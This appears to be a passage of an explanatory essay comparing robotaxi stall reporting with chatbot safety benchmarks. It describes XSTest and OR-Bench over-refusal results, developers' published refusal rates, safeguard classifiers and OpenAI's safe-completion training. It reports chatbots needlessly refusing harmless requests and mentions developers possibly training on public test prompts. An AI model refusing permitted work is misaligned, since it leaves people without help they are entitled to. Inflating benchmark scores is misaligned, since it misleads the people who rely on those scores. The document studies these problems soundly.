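San Francisco's data showed the opposite trend. Slides from the SFCTA (2023) show a steady rise in reported incidents from the start of driverless service to April 2023. At the August hearing, Julia Friedlander, speaking for the city, said June had the most incidents of any month. Both accounts can be true, because a fleet that drives four times as far with 60% fewer retrievals per mile still has 60% more retrievals. The city's total also included erratic driving and stalls that ended without a retrieval.

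Friedlander said that the city had recently discussed a handful of incidents with the companies, none of which was classed as a retrieval or a minimal risk condition. The city and the companies were largely counting different things. The DMV's 2026 definition of an immobilization would have produced a third count. In 62% of Cruise's retrievals, staff only cleared an obstruction or restarted the system. Only the 35% in which they drove the car back or had it towed would clearly count as immobilizations if they happened in a travel lane.

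Comparing states raises other difficulties. San Francisco's streets are narrower and busier than many in Phoenix, so cars could stall more often in San Francisco despite stricter reporting. Waymo can also send the same software to its whole fleet. If California's rule led the company to improve that software, stalls would fall in Texas and Arizona too, and comparing the states would wrongly suggest that the rule had no effect. The length of stalls might be a better test, because roadside teams are local and a company could hire more of them in California alone.

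The DMV's new count leaves out stalls that end with remote advice, which provides another way to test whether companies respond to what they have to report. If they do, they should try advice for longer before sending anyone, and the share of CPUC stoppage events that end in removal should fall after August 2026. Better software could also lower that share, but it should shorten the stalls as well. If the share falls while stalls get longer, the reporting rule is the more likely cause. Outsiders currently can't check this because of Waymo's confidentiality claims.

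### What the companies have said about their motives

No public document, testimony or engineer's statement seems to link a reporting rule directly to a decision about when a robotaxi should halt. The case for that link is an inference from incentives.

Some of the other motives are supported by direct evidence. Raman testified that remote staff had been too cautious, Vogt wrote that reducing remote assistance further would save little, and Ludwick said Waymo needed assertive cars to expand. All three have an interest in how their companies look, and none of their statements rules out that reporting also had an effect. A company would also have little reason to announce that it had let its cars block streets to improve its crash figures.

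Critics have also relied on inference. San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the 2023 hearing that full permission to expand would leave the companies no reason to work with her department. Her prediction is plausible, but she wasn't describing a decision she had seen a company make.

Internal records could provide better evidence. NHTSA asked Cruise for the reason behind every design change related to the braking incidents. Answers to a similar request about stalls, covering the months before and after California began counting them, could show whether anyone had changed a setting because of the count.

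## The same problem in chatbot safety tests

Chatbot developers face a similar trade-off between two errors, and researchers have measured both since 2023. A chatbot can answer a harmful request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, or needlessly refuse a harmless one. A chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers, just as a car that never moves would if only crashes were counted.

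The table shows two invented models that each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Model A refuses all of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0 | 3 |
| Score on harmful answers alone | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless requests refused | 100 | 4 |
| Total errors out of 200 | 100 | 7 |

Model A ranks higher if only harmful answers count, although nobody could use it for anything. Counting needless refusals as well reverses the ranking, but the total treats a bomb recipe and a refused cooking question as equally bad. If one harmful answer were more than 32 times as bad as a needless refusal, Model A would rank higher again.

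The ranking also depends on the mix of requests. With 10,000 harmless requests instead of 100 and the same error rates, a harmful answer would have to be 3,200 times as bad for Model A to rank higher. Reporting the two error rates separately is therefore more useful than combining them, because readers can then apply their own weights.

### How researchers began to measure needless refusals

Early safety tests mostly looked for harmful output. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, with 25 of each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, video games and historical events. Meta's Llama 2, for example, responded to a question about where to buy a can of coke as if it were a request for illegal drugs.

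The researchers also wrote 200 harmful prompts, mostly by changing a few words of the harmless ones, so that a model couldn't do well by answering everything. Three of them labeled the replies by hand. They tested two of the models with and without a safety-focused system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message.

| Model | Harmless prompts fully refused | Harmless prompts partly refused | Harmful prompts fully refused |
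|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

GPT-4 fully refused almost as many harmful prompts as Llama 2 with its original system prompt, but about a sixth as many harmless ones. A developer who looked only at the last column would still choose Llama 2 with that prompt.

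Röttger and colleagues suspect that the models were reacting to words such as "kill" rather than to the meaning of the whole question. A robotaxi that stopped for any traffic cone, even one on the sidewalk, would have a similar fault. Better recognition could reduce both kinds of error in chatbots, as it could in robotaxis.

By 2024, XSTest had become too easy for some newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore automated the writing of test prompts. One language model produced harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones that still sounded suspicious. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused. The test also includes 600 harmful prompts to detect models that answer everything.

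Chatbots that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The tradeoff varied between models, however. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo each refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, but Cui and colleagues found the GPT-4 models much safer on the harmful ones.

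The refusal rates on the hard prompts are a poor guide to how often models refuse in ordinary use. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of these prompts, but the researchers had selected prompts that models tended to refuse. The labels can also be wrong. In the researchers' worked example, about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote would be harmful, so a model that correctly refused one would be counted as making an error.

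### What developers publish now

Anthropic reports both errors in its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. One card's table of contents lists separate tests for requests that violate Anthropic's rules, benign requests and ambiguous ones. According to the *Claude 4 1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests, compared with 0.05% for its predecessor, Opus 4. It responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4.

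The rise in needless refusals may be due to chance. In a test of 10,000 prompts, it would mean eight refusals instead of five. But even a small real rise could matter, because people send far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose users send a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, and the rates are the same as in the test. The newer model would give about 15 fewer harmful answers and 300 more needless refusals, or about 20 more refusals for each harmful answer prevented. Many people would accept that exchange, but they would need both figures to judge it.

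More recent cards also describe both errors, but their summaries often use words instead of numbers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest needless-refusal rates of any recent model. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests", but that its rate of harmless replies to harmful requests was slightly lower than Opus 5's.

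Cybersecurity is still difficult, because the same request can come from someone protecting a computer or someone attacking it. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also needlessly refused more. Opus 5.5 went the other way. It helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of any model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests at the lowest. (A dual-use request has both legitimate and harmful uses.)

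Anthropic ran those Opus 5.5 tests without some of the safeguards it applies in production. This matters because separate programs called classifiers also screen requests, and they can turn away a request that the model itself would have answered. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). When they do trigger, a less capable model answers instead, so the user may still get some help.

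The 5% counts sessions, each of which can contain many requests, and includes justified blocks, so it isn't a rate of needless refusals. A later figure has the same problem. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

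Suppose the older version blocked 1,000 requests, 600 of them needlessly, and the newer one blocks 450 of the same requests. The number of needless blocks could now be anywhere from 50 to 450, depending on which requests it stopped blocking. If the safeguards are as robust as before, as Anthropic says, most of the missing blocks were probably needless, but the total doesn't show this.

A better way to measure how much safeguards reduce performance is to run the same model with and without them. Fable and Mythos allow this comparison because they are the same model with different levels of protection. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) interprets Anthropic's own results as showing that cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench score by 5.1 points, on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. This is one blogger's interpretation, but the comparison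 is good. A robotaxi company could similarly test two thresholds for stopping the car on the same street recordings.

Other developers have also measured needless refusals. Cui and colleagues took their definition of the term from Meta, OpenAI and Google, and noted that Meta reported far fewer needless refusals with Llama 3. But Meta had replaced XSTest with private prompts, so outsiders couldn't repeat its test. Rates from two developers' private prompts can't be compared directly, because one set may be easier than the other.

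Results from public tests can be hard to interpret too. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic needless-refusal tests as "close to saturated" across six models, because the models now refuse very few of the prompts. The models may have become better at recognizing harmless requests, or developers may have trained them on published prompts or close copies.

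The problem persists in models that listen to speech. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of such models, measured needless-refusal rates of 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni. The average rate fell when the models also received a written description of the background.

Some well-known safety tests measure only whether a model rejects harmful requests. Cui and colleagues include AdvBench and SORRY-Bench in this group. They also criticize research on defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These studies often report how many attacks a defense stops but not how many harmless requests it blocks. When Cui's team measured both for several defenses, most made models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. A score on harmful requests is still useful, but someone using it to choose a model also needs a score on harmless requests.

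### Safe completions

Counting refusals still treats each reply as a yes or a no. In August 2025, OpenAI described a way to train models on the quality of the answer instead. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each reply a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward during training is

r = h × s

Suppose someone asks a question that could help either a student or a criminal. A full answer with dangerous detail might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous steps might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the partial answer. (These scores are invented.)

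For a robotaxi, the closest equivalent is pulling over to the curb, which avoids both the risk of driving on and the obstruction of stopping in the lane. A score based only on whether the car crashes gives the developer no credit for finding that third option.

Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They then compared OpenAI's o3, which was trained to comply or refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained to give safe completions. Each model replied four times to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT.

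GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it scored higher for helpfulness. The experimental pair is better evidence for the training method, because o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. In that pair, safety improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on benign and malicious ones overall, though it fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity.

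Helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts. It rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of a bare refusal. The experiment therefore shows a clear improvement in how the model refuses and a smaller one in how well it handles harmless requests.

OpenAI also had outside reviewers, who had not seen its safety policy, judge the models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties.

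The method can hide some needless refusals, because a reply can earn a high helpfulness score by offering alternatives. If a reply to a harmless question offers only alternatives, XSTest counts it as a full refusal, but OpenAI's four-point scale could give it a 3. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked a technical question about igniting fireworks. GPT-5 declined to give the figures but offered a checklist for suppliers and a calculation template without numbers. A licensed professional might still call that a refusal.

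*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. As more chatbots reply this way, simple refusal counts will become harder to interpret, because a chatbot can withhold what the user needed without using any stock refusal phrase.

### Did measuring needless refusals change the models?

The clearest case is Llama 2. Röttger and colleagues had described its needless refusals in an earlier version of their paper, and they write that Meta removed the original system prompt in response to "this, and other criticism". They give their work only part of the credit, although they have an interest in showing that it mattered. In their test, removing the system prompt reduced full refusals of harmless prompts from 38% to 14%.

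The same project also pushed a developer toward more refusals. After the researchers told Mistral that its model complied with dangerous requests, the company added a note explaining that the model was intentionally unmoderated, and created a version with a safety prompt. XSTest could reveal the error each company had neglected because it tests for both needless refusals and compliance with dangerous requests.

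Other improvements began before these tests were published. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate fell from 57.4% in the March 2023 version to 38.4% in the June 2023 version and 12.7% in the January 2024 version. XSTest appeared in August 2023 and OR-Bench in May 2024, so neither can explain the first fall, and OR-Bench can't explain the second. OpenAI may have responded to users' complaints or to its own tests. The January 2024 version also refused only 62% of harmful prompts, so part of the improvement came from answering more prompts of all kinds.

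Claude's rate of refusing harmless prompts fell from 91% for Claude 3 Opus to 43.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Cui's team built OR-Bench at about the same time as the newer model came out. Google's Gemini rose from 9.7% for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 88% for 1.5 Pro, while becoming much safer on harmful prompts. XSTest was already public by then, so publishing a measure doesn't force every developer to improve on it.

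The evidence that complaints mattered is better for the Fable models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi called the range of biology questions that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model "sometimes comically" broad. When Anthropic released the next version in September 2026, it said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* that it had taken steps to address customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. The accompanying card reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though Anthropic says the classifiers still block some benign uses.

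Complaints and measurement probably worked together here. Customers can report that a chatbot refuses too much, but the developer needs counts to check whether a change has helped. Competition may have added pressure, since a customer can take a refused question to another company's chatbot. None of these changes comes with a document that separates the three influences, and neither do the robotaxi companies' decisions about halting.

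Developers can also use a measurement in training to change a model directly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a training method that, for harmless prompts, averages two scores, one for following the instruction helpfully and one for not refusing. This doesn't show that a published refusal rate would change the models of a company that doesn't train on it.

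### Where the parallel fails

A needless refusal usually affects only the person who asked. They can rephrase the question, try another chatbot or cancel their subscription, and the developer loses money if enough customers leave. A stalled robotaxi mostly holds up people who never chose to use it, such as bus riders stuck behind it. In the multitask model's terms, these people can't reward the second task the way chatbot customers already do. Without a reporting rule, a developer therefore has more reason to reduce needless refusals than a robotaxi company has to reduce stalls.

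There are exceptions. If a chatbot refuses to help a security team repair widely used software, the people who rely on that software may suffer too. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has safeguards designed for their work. Cities have no similar way to request robotaxis that stall less often near fire stations.

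Chatbots are also much easier to test than robotaxis. Researchers can give 32 models the same 1,000 prompts and know exactly how many chances each model had to make a mistake, while San Francisco had to estimate stall rates from incomplete reports and uncertain mileage. Researchers can also repeat a prompt, but a robotaxi never blocks a fire engine in quite the same way twice, although a company can replay its recordings in a simulator.

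Fixed prompts also have weaknesses. Röttger and colleagues found that small changes in wording could turn a refusal into an answer, and that GPT-4 sometimes replied differently to the same prompt. Unlike robotaxi companies, which can't know next month's stalls in advance, chatbot developers can train on a public test. This raises their score without necessarily improving answers to questions that aren't on the test.

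The two fields also differ in who controls the evidence. Robotaxi companies must report crashes, while chatbot developers run most of the tests behind their published refusal rates, choose the prompts and decide how much detail to give. But anyone with access to a chatbot can check the developer's claim by running XSTest or OR-Bench on it, whereas nobody outside Waymo can run a similar check on its stalls.
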